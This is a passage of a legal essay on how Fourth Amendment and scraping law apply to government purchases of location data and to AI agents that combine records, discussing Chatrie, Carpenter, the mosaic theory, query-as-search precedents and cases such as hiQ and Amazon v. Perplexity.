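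The majority also left the established exceptions to the warrant requirement in place, including consent. Justice Alito complained in dissent that police would now need a warrant whenever they get phone location records from another party, however harmless the request. His reading would cover purchases, but a dissent is not binding, and the majority did not adopt that reading.

After *Chatrie*, it is difficult to argue that looking through someone's location history is not a search when the government has bought the data. A trial judge could still accept the consent argument, now weaker, without contradicting the Supreme Court, but would have to explain why the seller can give the government something the user never agreed to share.

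### Is Kerr's own condition now met?

Kerr added a caveat to his conclusion, based on his theory of equilibrium adjustment. The theory describes how courts change Fourth Amendment rules when technology or social practice shifts the balance of power between the police and the public. To restore roughly the old balance, judges tighten the rules when a new tool makes surveillance much easier and loosen them when criminals gain the advantage. In Kerr's view, the Supreme Court made two adjustments in *Carpenter*. It gave customers rights in records that the third-party doctrine would have left unprotected, and it required a warrant where the government could previously have used a subpoena.

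He imagined a world that might justify a third, in which phone companies routinely sold location records to the government at reasonable prices and investigators could get anyone's complete history with either "a search warrant or dollars". Judges might then limit companies' power to consent. In 2021 he thought this was only a theoretical possibility, for three reasons.

One was legal uncertainty about whether *Carpenter* covered short periods or location data from apps, and so which purchases avoided its warrant requirement. *Chatrie* has removed most of that uncertainty for phones. It remains for other records agencies can buy, such as databases of number plates recorded by roadside cameras. Lower courts had disagreed about whether querying those databases can be a search.

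He also saw no public evidence that purchases were replacing warrants. His main example was the IRS, where one office had used Venntel in two investigations and found nothing useful. The evidence has grown since then. The FBI has confirmed that it buys location data, and police departments in cities and small towns have bought Fog's service, which draws on data from more than 250 million phones. In one investigation, Missouri's highway patrol obtained an average of 263 locations a day for a phone, more than two and a half times the rate in *Carpenter*.

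The timing of the purchases is only weak evidence that agencies bought data to avoid *Carpenter*. ICE bought its Venntel licences on 7 August 2018, about six weeks after the ruling, and Tokson thinks it probably did so to avoid it. But the IRS had started using Venntel in 2017, before the Supreme Court decided the case, so agencies also had other reasons to buy.

Finally, Kerr wrote that an adjustment responds to "seismic shifts, not tremors", and that purchases would justify one only if they became so common and predictable that they made the *Carpenter* rule almost worthless. He pointed out that buying a particular suspect's records is difficult in practice, because a seller must hold them in a form that connects them to that person, and the agency must know where to buy them.

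AI agents reduce some of these difficulties. In the Swiss experiment, agents matched phone trails to named people for about $2 each, and an agent could also search many brokers' catalogues. Agents cannot supply a trail that no broker holds, and there is no public evidence that government agencies use them on bought location data. In a passage that Tokson quotes, the advisers who studied intelligence agencies' purchases in 2022 wrote that commercial data covers "nearly everyone" in detail that agencies could once get only by targeting individuals, for example through wiretaps or physical surveillance. That broader change is close to the shift in power that equilibrium adjustment is meant to correct.

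The public evidence only partly meets Kerr's condition. Purchases are common, and the data can be more detailed than the records in *Carpenter*, but nobody outside the agencies knows how often investigators buy data when they would otherwise have needed a warrant. Sellers and agencies keep the purchases secret, so this gap is as much a weakness in the test as in the evidence.

The majority in *Chatrie* also did not apply such a demanding test. Kagan mentioned that Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 two years later, but her reasoning depended on what the police could do with the database, however often they used it. A judge who followed that approach would ask what an agency could learn from the data it buys, and would have less reason to wait for proof that purchases had become routine.

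### Why judges rarely see the question

Most people whose records an agency buys never learn of the purchase, because the agency has no general duty to notify them and often uses the data only to decide where to investigate next.

In 2018 ICE noticed from location data that phones were crossing the border between Mexico and a closed fried-chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona. It told the local police, who pulled over the restaurant's owner and found drugs. ICE then got a warrant to search the building and found a tunnel. The police left the phone tracking out of their records and at first said the traffic stop was for an "equipment violation". A defence lawyer reading the file would have seen a traffic stop and a valid warrant, but no sign that location data had led to them.

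Babel Street's contracts forbid agencies to use Locate X data as evidence or mention it in court, according to Tokson. Investigators can still use it as a lead and then find other evidence to present. Police departments that use Fog also generally keep it out of court records.

Most people the police track with purchased location data are never charged, so they have no trial at which to object. When Missouri's highway patrol investigated the murder of a snake breeder, it bought a month of location data for a phone that turned out to belong to the family's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing. A defendant can only challenge a search of his own data, so the murderers could not have challenged the purchase of the babysitter's.

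She could in principle have sued, but anyone who sues in federal court must show standing, meaning that the government's conduct has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a foreign surveillance law, and the Supreme Court rejected their case because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Someone who suspects that an agency has bought her location data has the same problem. Freedom of information requests can help, but the records may not name anyone. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained spreadsheets of location points that CBP had bought from Venntel, but to find herself in them, a person would have to recognise her own movements among hundreds of thousands of points.

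Defendants who find out about a purchase may gain little. Courts often admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officers acted in good faith, and Timothy Carpenter stayed in prison because the agents had relied on a statute. The government would have a weaker claim to good faith if it had bought the data. The good-faith exception usually protects officers who relied on a warrant, a statute or a binding court decision, and agencies buying data have mainly relied on their own lawyers.

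Judges can react strongly when they learn of such secrecy. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), Baltimore police had found a suspect with a device that imitates a phone tower, and had agreed not to disclose the technology. A Maryland appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence and criticised the secrecy as hostile to constitutional principles. A similar challenge to bought data would probably begin when a defence lawyer asks why the police stopped a particular car and a judge orders them to answer. The case could then take years. Police obtained the warrant in Chatrie's case in June 2019, and the Fourth Circuit has yet to decide whether it was valid.

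## Can combining lawfully obtained records become a search?

Combining lawfully obtained records might count as a search. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that the government conducted a search when it compiled or used a long record of people's movements in public, even though anyone could have watched each movement. But no court appears to have ruled that joining ordinary public records is a search.

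Suppose a federal agency wants to know who is organising protests against a planned detention centre in the Georgia nurse's town. It gives its AI agent a purchased location file without names, a tool for scraping public posts, and access to the county's property records. The agent finds a phone that was at all three planning meetings and is at one house most nights. The deed gives the nurse's name. The agent then searches a local forum for someone whose details match hers and finds complaints, posted under a false name, about night shifts on a children's ward. It reports her name, her job, her political opinions and the dates on which she visited a clinic.

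An agency lawyer could defend each step separately, because the broker agreed to sell the file, the nurse published the posts, and anyone can read a deed. But the agent's report contains things that the broker, the forum's readers and the county clerk did not know.

### The mosaic theory

Under the mosaic theory, collecting or combining many records can be a search even if obtaining each one is not. For example, police might need a warrant to track a car for three months but not for three minutes (Tokson, 2020, *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*).

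Judges traditionally assessed police work one step at a time. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a judge considers each act separately. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls this the sequential approach. Under this approach, the Fourth Amendment does not apply if no single step is a search.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, departed from that approach in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), which the Supreme Court later decided as *Jones*. The tracker on Antoine Jones's car had reported its position every seven seconds while the car was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data over 28 days. Judge Douglas Ginsburg accepted that a stranger could have seen any one of the journeys, but he put the chance of a stranger seeing all of them at "essentially nil". He reasoned that together they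 revealed things that no single journey did. In his example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that visit followed a few weeks later by one to a baby supply shop suggests that she is pregnant.

Ginsburg's main precedent was *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the Supreme Court let the FBI refuse to release people's criminal histories, although the convictions were already public. The Court saw a "vast difference" between files scattered across courthouses and a computerised summary in one place. The agent's report on the nurse is a summary of that kind. But the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so the case applies to the Fourth Amendment only by analogy.

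In *Jones*, the Supreme Court ruled for the defendant because agents had trespassed on his car by attaching the tracker, and the majority did not need to consider the mosaic theory. Five justices supported some form of it in two separate opinions. Kerr finds three different tests in the case:

- Ginsburg considered what a stranger was likely to observe.
- Justice Alito considered how society expects police to investigate that kind of crime, so long-term tracking might not be a search if the offence is "extraordinary".
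- Justice Sotomayor considered whether the government can learn people's beliefs and habits "more or less at will".

The nurse has a good argument under all three tests. No neighbour would have compiled the report, few police forces would once have spent weeks of detectives' time on a protest organiser, and the agency learned her politics by typing a request. But Ginsburg's and Alito's tests depend on what people expect, so they would protect her less as people got used to agents doing such work.

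### The planes over Baltimore

In 2020 a contractor for the Baltimore police flew planes over the city in daylight and photographed about 90% of it once a second. Each person appeared as a dot. Police kept the images for 45 days and could follow a dot backwards or forwards in time from the scene of a crime. A community group sued, and in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) the Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 that accessing the images was a search.

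The police argued that the dots were anonymous and that the planes lost track of people every night. The majority replied that officers could identify a person from context, such as the house where their dot started and ended the day, and could combine the images with data from their street cameras and number plate readers. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Carpenter*, where Chief Justice Roberts noted that the government could deduce the suspect's movements from tower records "in combination with other information".

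These rulings come closest to the situation of the agency's agent, because the judges in both considered what the records would reveal once officers combined them with other records. In both cases, however, the government already had an extensive record of movements. Neither court held that looking up the owner of a house or reading her public posts would be a search.

### Kerr's objections and the replies

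Kerr thinks courts should reject the mosaic theory. He points out that combining facts about a suspect used to be considered good police work and a normal way to build probable cause for a warrant. He also doubts that judges could apply the theory consistently, because they would have to answer several questions that don't come up under the sequential approach.

Courts would have to decide which records to group together. In *Jones*, investigators also watched the suspects in person and obtained four months of tower records. If a court counted all of these, it would need a reason to leave out credit card statements or the addresses of websites a suspect had visited. In the nurse's case, a court would have to decide whether to group the deed and the forum posts with the location file.

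Courts would also need to decide how long monitoring can last before it becomes a search, and how to measure that time. Kerr imagines a tracker that records for one hour a day over 28 days, which could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. In another of his examples, police follow someone for five days, give up, and follow the same person for three more days a few years later. Under a seven-day limit, they have conducted a search only if the earlier days still count.

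Courts would also have to decide whether the search begins when officers collect the records, when they put them in one database, or when someone analyses them. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so the answer matters when a private company does part of the work. In the nurse's case, a broker collected the records and the agency combined them.

Kerr adds that settling these questions would take years, that the technology would be obsolete by then, and that the theory would discourage legislators from passing privacy laws. If old rules protect too little, he would rather have judges declare that a particular step is always a search, as the Supreme Court did with bugging a phone booth in *Katz*.

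Defenders of the theory can answer some of this by pointing out that judges already draw somewhat arbitrary lines in criminal procedure. The Supreme Court generally requires a judge to review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, drafted a statute in 2012 that would require reasonable suspicion to follow someone in public for more than 20 minutes and probable cause for more than 48 hours. That would settle how long police may watch someone, but not which records to group together.

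Lower courts have found the theory hard to apply. Tokson reported in 2020 that Kerr had found some courts accepting it after *Carpenter* and others rejecting it. *Masterpiece or Mess* (2021) described lower courts as struggling with a mess that recent decisions had made.

AI agents could make some of Kerr's problems easier to solve. A detective's work on a suspect may be spread over months, several notebooks and two police forces, while an agent's work often starts with one instruction and leaves a log of every source it opened. A court could decide whether the whole task, starting from the agency's instruction, counts as a search. Officers would then know beforehand whether they needed a warrant, and the warrant could list the datasets and the facts the agent may look for. An agency could evade this rule by splitting a job into small tasks, or by building profiles of everyone before any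 investigation began, so courts would still need some way of grouping tasks.

### What Chatrie does to the theory

Before the Supreme Court heard *Chatrie*, a Fourth Circuit panel used the mosaic theory against the defendant. In *United States v. Chatrie* (2024), it relied on *Maynard* and *Beautiful Struggle* to rule that two hours of location data were too little to amount to a search. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the panel called the data an "individual trip viewed in isolation", which showed nothing about what Chatrie did repeatedly. If only the combined records are protected, police can collect any single piece without a warrant.

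The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Kagan wrote that Fourth Amendment protection has never begun only when an intrusion "goes too far". Her objections to a time limit are much like Kerr's objections to the mosaic theory. Kerr had imagined state and federal investigators each tracking the same suspect for five days under a seven-day limit, and Kagan asked whether simultaneous state and federal investigations would double the amount of data the government could take. She also treated one step, obtaining a phone's location history, as a search every time, which is roughly what Kerr had recommended in 2012.

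Kagan's approach protects the nurse's location data well. Data placing her at a planning meeting for a single afternoon is enough to make the lookup a search, and she does not need to show that the agency combined it with other records. The agency needs a warrant before its agent looks up her phone in the file, unless a judge accepts that the broker could consent on her behalf.

The same reasoning could weaken her claim to the rest of the report. A government lawyer could argue that if protected data stays protected even in small amounts, quantity should not matter for unprotected data either, however much is collected. Kagan also quoted an older ruling that a search is "good or bad when it starts". Looking up a deed is not a search when it starts, and on this view repeating the lookup a thousand times does not make it one.

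But Kagan wrote that the "quality or quantity" of the information doesn't matter once the Fourth Amendment applies, which leaves open what makes it apply. She also relied on *Jones* and *Carpenter*, where the scale of the tracking was part of why the Court found a search. Her main concern about scale was that police could choose their two hours from an "all-encompassing database", which she called "a virtual panopticon". The amount of data the government can look at therefore still matters, even though the amount officers take no longer does.

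The nurse could argue that an agent with access to enough public sources amounts to such a database, since it can assemble a profile of anyone on request. That would extend *Chatrie* considerably. Kagan was describing a single store of precise records that a company had already made about everyone who used the service, and the law has long treated deeds and public posts as open to anyone.

### Number plate readers as a test

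Lower courts now face this problem in cases about cameras that read number plates. Each photograph shows a car on a public road, where the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy. But police can search the combined photographs from a network of cameras made by companies such as Flock.

On 1 October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, excluded Flock camera evidence from a drug trafficking case against Melisa Kyle. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Hill found a deputy had searched for Kyle's car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill cited *Chatrie*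 repeatedly and broke with a consistent line of rulings that had allowed these searches because the cameras do not follow a person minute by minute.

Other judges disagree. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court Rules* (2026) reported a ruling for the government two weeks before Hill's. According to Sanders, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive in November and relied on the rule about public roads. Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) instead reads recent federal and state cases as indicating that warrantless use is unconstitutional.

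*Chatrie* supports both sides. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the surveillance there was confined to public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. That distinction helps Lewis, but Kagan also endorsed *Carpenter*'s conclusion that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, including those in public. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which litigated *Chatrie*, argues that it makes little sense to protect a person inside a private place but not on the way there and back.

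Fifty sightings in a month is sparse compared with the 101 locations a day in *Carpenter*, but an agent could fill some of the gaps by joining the record with other sources. If a camera photographs the nurse's car near a hospital at 6:40 every evening, her employer's website and her posts about night shifts indicate where she is for the next twelve hours. Judges who allow these searches because the cameras miss so much may have to reconsider if agencies routinely combine records this way.

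### Is a query a search?

A court could also treat the agent's query as a search in its own right, rather than asking whether the combined records amount to one. The main precedent comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad. The collection includes their messages with Americans, and the FBI has searched the stored messages for particular Americans.

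Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists and later learned that some of the evidence had come from Section 702. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the collection but held that querying the stored messages was a separate Fourth Amendment event that also had to be reasonable. The judges compared the stored messages to a phone seized lawfully during an arrest, which police still need a warrant to search. They also worried that the FBI could search a vast store of messages for an American on the mere chance of finding something. The case went back to the trial court, where a judge ruled in December 2024 that the FBI had needed a warrant for its queries but let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith.

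This approach departs from the traditional view, described by Kerr, that the Fourth Amendment regulates how the government acquires information but not how it later analyses that information. The approach could help the nurse even if a judge found that the agency bought the location file lawfully, because the agency might still have to justify looking up her phone. The government would reply that a seller who consents to a sale also consents to the buyer using what it bought.

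*Hasbajrami* gives much less support for treating a query of the posts and the deed as a search. The messages in that case were private when the government collected them, so the later query could still invade a privacy interest. Kerr cites a 2008 decision in which New Jersey's highest court held that running a man's name through a database of criminal records was not a search, because the records were public.

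Agents also make it harder to say what a query is. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the restrictions on Section 702 searches apply when an analyst enters an identifier for an American, such as a name or email address, which the system records. A language model matches by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organising a protest, it can return someone whose messages never contain the word "protest" and whose name nobody typed. The agency in the nurse's town found her this way, though its analyst had never heard of her.

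*Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), by the advocacy group Restore the Fourth, argues that each time a government model takes in an American's communications, the law should treat it as a query and a separate Fourth Amendment event. That would close the gap, but it would also cover software that sorts or translates messages and reports nothing about anyone. A narrower rule could apply only when the agent's answer singles out a person. It would cover the report on the nurse, but the agency could not always know beforehand that it needed a warrant. The agency could address this by having the agent withhold names until a judge approved their release, much as police in *Chatrie* first received phone records without names.

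### Is an inference a search?

The agent's most revealing statements about the nurse, that she wrote the posts and that she is asleep at home in the daytime, are inferences that appear in none of the three sources. The obvious precedent is *Kyllo*, the case about the heat-sensing camera. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

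The dissenters in *Kyllo* objected that the camera had measured only the outside of the walls, and that the police had inferred what was happening inside. Scalia replied that an inference does not excuse a search, citing *United States v. Karo* (1984). In that case, police inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court held that this was a search.

That principle prevents the government from defending its use of a location trail by arguing that the trail only suggests where the nurse was. It does not make inference itself a search. In both cases the police used a device to gather something new and then reasoned from it. A detective who reads a deed and a forum post and guesses that the same woman is behind both has not conducted a search under existing law. To treat an agent's similar inferences as a search, a court would have to decide that the agent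 is different because it can do this for every house in the county.

In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch similarly asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two invades his reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer could follow him for the same time without a warrant. The majority was willing to accept that the method matters, but only for phone location.

In the experiments described earlier, agents sometimes named the wrong person, which raises a further difficulty. If the agency's agent attributed the posts to another nurse on the same ward, it would have revealed nothing private about her, yet investigators might question her. A rule about inferences would have to cover the attempt even when the inference is wrong, which fits Kagan's statement that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds.

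### Tools that anyone can buy

*Kyllo* also gives the government an argument, because Scalia limited his rule to technology that is "not in general public use". Consumers can already subscribe to agents that browse the web and compare what they find. The government could argue that people cannot reasonably expect the police not to use an agent to look them up when any neighbour could do the same.

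Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Kyllo*, called this limit "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the majority had applied it correctly, because companies had made thousands of similar cameras and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. Scalia answered that earlier cases had treated public use as relevant, and that the Court did not need to re-examine the point because heat-sensing was plainly not routine. So the Court has not explained how common a tool must be or committed itself to keeping the limit. Kagan cited *Kyllo* several times in *Chatrie* but did not use the limit.

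Even if a court applied it, the answer would depend on what counts as the technology. The language model is in wide use, but the agency's system also includes a location file covering millions of phones, which ordinary people cannot easily buy, so the public cannot do what the whole system does. The argument is much stronger for the deed and the posts, since a curious neighbour with an ordinary subscription could perhaps find and match them. Whether the neighbour's agent would do so depends on the developer's rules, so a company's decision about what its product refuses could affect what police may do without a warrant.

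### Processing that nobody reads

The agent examined the trails of everyone in the file to find the nurse. It discarded nearly all of them, and no official saw the ones it discarded. The law is unsettled on whether the agency also searched the people whose trails were discarded.

In a 2005 article on computer searches, Kerr argued that a search happens when information is exposed to human observation, for example on a screen. The Supreme Court's statement in *Karo* that it had never treated "potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy" as searches supports this view. On this view, the agency searched only the people in the AI agent's report.

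Gorsuch, by contrast, took the view in *Chatrie* that the first search took place when Google looked through the data. Peikoff's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* (2026) similarly describes the warrant as an order to search the location histories of more than 500 million people. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, Chatrie's lawyers compared the warrant to one for opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might hold contraband. The majority left that argument to the Fourth Circuit. If the Fourth Circuit accepts it, agencies will struggle to claim that an AI agent's scan of a whole file affects only the people the agent reports.

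In *Smith*, Justice Blackmun treated the phone company's switches as the equivalent of a human operator. If giving information to a machine can defeat a person's privacy claim, the government has a weak case for arguing that its own machine cannot conduct a search.

The government might instead rely on *Jacobsen*, the damaged-parcel case, where the Court also held that a chemical test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. An agent that reported only proof of a crime might not be conducting a search either, but the agency's agent reported attendance at a meeting, which is lawful.

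A rule that depends on human readers would also miss cases where software acts on its own findings. If the agent put the nurse on a list for extra questioning at airports and no analyst ever opened her file, the government would still have used facts about her private life.

### The four premises, one at a time

These arguments raise the third-party doctrine again, because the government would rely on it for much of what the agent used. Some of the doctrine's four numbered premises are stronger than others.

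1. *The disclosure was voluntary.* Agents were never needed to defeat this premise for the location file. The Supreme Court had already rejected it for phone location in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. For the forum posts, agents leave it almost intact, because the nurse chose to publish them. She did not choose to publish her name with them, and the agent supplied it, but a patient reader who knew her could have done the same. The deed is an odd case. She had little choice about the public record if she wanted to own a house, yet that has never protected it, since the government relies there on the record being public and not on her having volunteered it.

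2. *The person accepted the risk that the recipient would pass the information on.* Agents weaken this as an account of what people have accepted until now. Someone who posts about her work under a false name accepts that strangers will read it. She has not obviously accepted that a government program will connect it to her deed and her clinic visits, which used to be too much trouble for anyone to attempt. But agents may strengthen the premise later. Once everyone knows that any post can lead back to its author, the government can say that people post at their own risk. The best answer is Blackmun's footnote in *Smith* about warrantless entries announced on television, where he would have asked what people ought to expect. That footnote fits an agency that announces its own monitoring. It fits less well if private companies and their customers have made everyone wary.

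3. *The records revealed little.* Agents do the most damage here. A deed reveals the price of a house and who bought it. Joined with a phone trail and a few posts, it reveals who goes to which meetings and what she thinks. In *Miller* and *Smith*, the justices looked at each kind of record alone, as judges still do, and agents make that a poor guide to what the government can learn from it. Yet the dissenters in both cases had said as much about bank and telephone records in the 1970s without any help from computers. Just Security notes that the Court has not fully explained why obtaining bank records is not a search when obtaining location history is. Agents make that harder to explain, but they do not free lower courts from *Miller*.

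4. *Watching many people was expensive.* For location, this had stopped being true before agents existed, and Kagan needed only "the click of a button" to make the point. For reading what people write and matching it to other records, the cost lasted longer, because software could not do it well. Agents have now removed much of that cost, which makes this their clearest factual effect. Its legal effect is less direct. Neither *Miller* nor *Smith* mentioned cost, so a judge cannot say that agents have disproved a reason the Court gave. The argument has to go through equilibrium adjustment, and it requires a court to accept that a practical obstacle was part of the protection people had. Five justices accepted that for a car in *Jones*, and majorities accepted it for phones in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. The nurse would be asking for the same treatment for a deed, some forum posts and the work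 of connecting them.

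## What law binds a private person or company whose agent buys or scrapes personal data?

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it would not stop a landlord, an employer or a rival campaign group from using the same agent to investigate the nurse. Private users in the United States are subject to various other laws that restrict breaking into computers, breaking contracts and buying certain records, such as credit reports, but these laws do little to protect facts that someone has already published. European Union law protects published facts too. In both places, whoever uses an agent is usually responsible for what it copies, buys and signs.

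### When private work counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment applies when a private person acts as the government's instrument. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test crews for drugs in certain situations. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

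Lower courts usually consider whether officials knew of a search and went along with it, and whether the private person meant to help them. In *United States v. Jarrett* (2003), a hacker in Turkey broke into a Virginia man's computer, found child abuse images and sent them to American police. The FBI had thanked the hacker for an earlier tip and assured him he would not be prosecuted. The Fourth Circuit held that he had not acted for the government, because the FBI learned of this break-in only afterwards.

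In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), by contrast, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that a child protection centre had conducted a government search by opening a man's email. Federal law gave the centre special duties and powers to handle reports of child abuse images.

A volunteer whose agent happens to find a fugitive can therefore call the police without turning his search into the government's. If a detective asked him to run the agent, the search would probably be the government's. A company that regularly ran agents to police specifications would also have trouble arguing that its searches were private.

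### Scraping and the anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds the access they have, and so obtains information. Companies can also sue under it, but they must show that they lost at least $5,000 within a year, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

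The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken about $5,000 to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction, 6–3. Justice Barrett wrote that the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to reach. She compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

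The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this reasoning to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block its programs. The court concluded that the statute probably does not cover pages anyone can open without a password, because they have no gate. This was an early-stage decision, not a final ruling, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes it as still binding in that circuit.

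Scraping open web pages can still carry legal risk. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an Eleventh Circuit decision that binds federal courts in Georgia, rivals of a company that published free life insurance quotes hired someone whose program collected more than 43 million of them. The court held that this could amount to stealing a trade secret, even though anyone could request a quote. The reasoning resembles the mosaic theory, since the collection had protection that the individual quotes lacked. But the ruling protected the company's business, and a person whose details were in a scraped database could not rely on it.

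### Scraping and contracts

hiQ won the argument about hacking but lost the lawsuit. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The following month, hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban.

The same judge ruled for the scraper in *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraping tools and scraped data, including data from Facebook and Instagram. Chen decided that Meta's terms, which governed people's use of those services, did not forbid copying public pages while logged out, and that Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped from behind a login. Meta then dropped the rest of the case, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

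Under these two cases, an agent that opens an account usually accepts the site's terms, and copying against those terms is a breach of contract. If the agent reads public pages without logging in, the site may not have a contract to enforce. However, Chen was interpreting Meta's terms at the time, and a company can rewrite its terms to mention visitors who have not logged in. Whether those visitors have agreed to anything is a separate question.

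In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), another judge, William Alsup, dismissed similar claims by the social network X. He reasoned partly that X was using state contract law to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. Other judges do not have to follow either Bright Data decision.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Until August 2026, no federal appeals court had decided whether an AI agent's visit to a website counts as a visit by the agent's developer. Perplexity AI makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, and the user's browser carries out those instructions. According to the record before the court, only the user's computer exchanged data with Amazon's computers.

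Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's agents. Labelling the Assistant's traffic would have made it easy to block, and Perplexity refused to do so. Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update to get round the block, according to *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

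Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had given permission.

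The Ninth Circuit suspended her order and heard the appeal in June. At the hearing, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. On 4 August the panel instead concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. It reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court added that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and that courts should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

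EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, praised the ruling as legally and technically correct. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* had warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who study websites with automated tools. That is a good reason for caution, but a narrow anti-hacking law also leaves more room for people who scrape for worse purposes.

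The ruling depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Cooley notes that a company might "access" a site itself if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, the agent browsed from a virtual computer that OpenAI ran, so a website could argue that OpenAI, not the user, had visited it. Which company is exposed to liability may therefore depend on the agent's design, even when the user and the copied profile are the same.

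The court also declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable under contract or tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In comments below McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a blog post on the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. He asks what this means for those users, who might now face claims from Amazon. He also worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if every site could set its own conditions for a visit.

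On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's servers directly, that would undermine the factual basis of the ruling.

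Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September. It notified users that continued access by an unauthorised agent breached conditions they had agreed to. Amazon accused Muse of scraping account data and appearing to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. Constantin observes that Amazon relied on contract law rather than hacking law in both disputes.

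In all of these cases, a company sued to protect its own business. The people whose profiles hiQ copied were not parties, and LinkedIn could have sold hiQ the same profiles if its privacy policy had allowed it.

### Europe protects published data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public. Anyone who collects it needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. If they get the data from a source other than the person, they must also generally tell the person within a month. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, such as looking up an old school friend, but not a landlord's checks on applicants.

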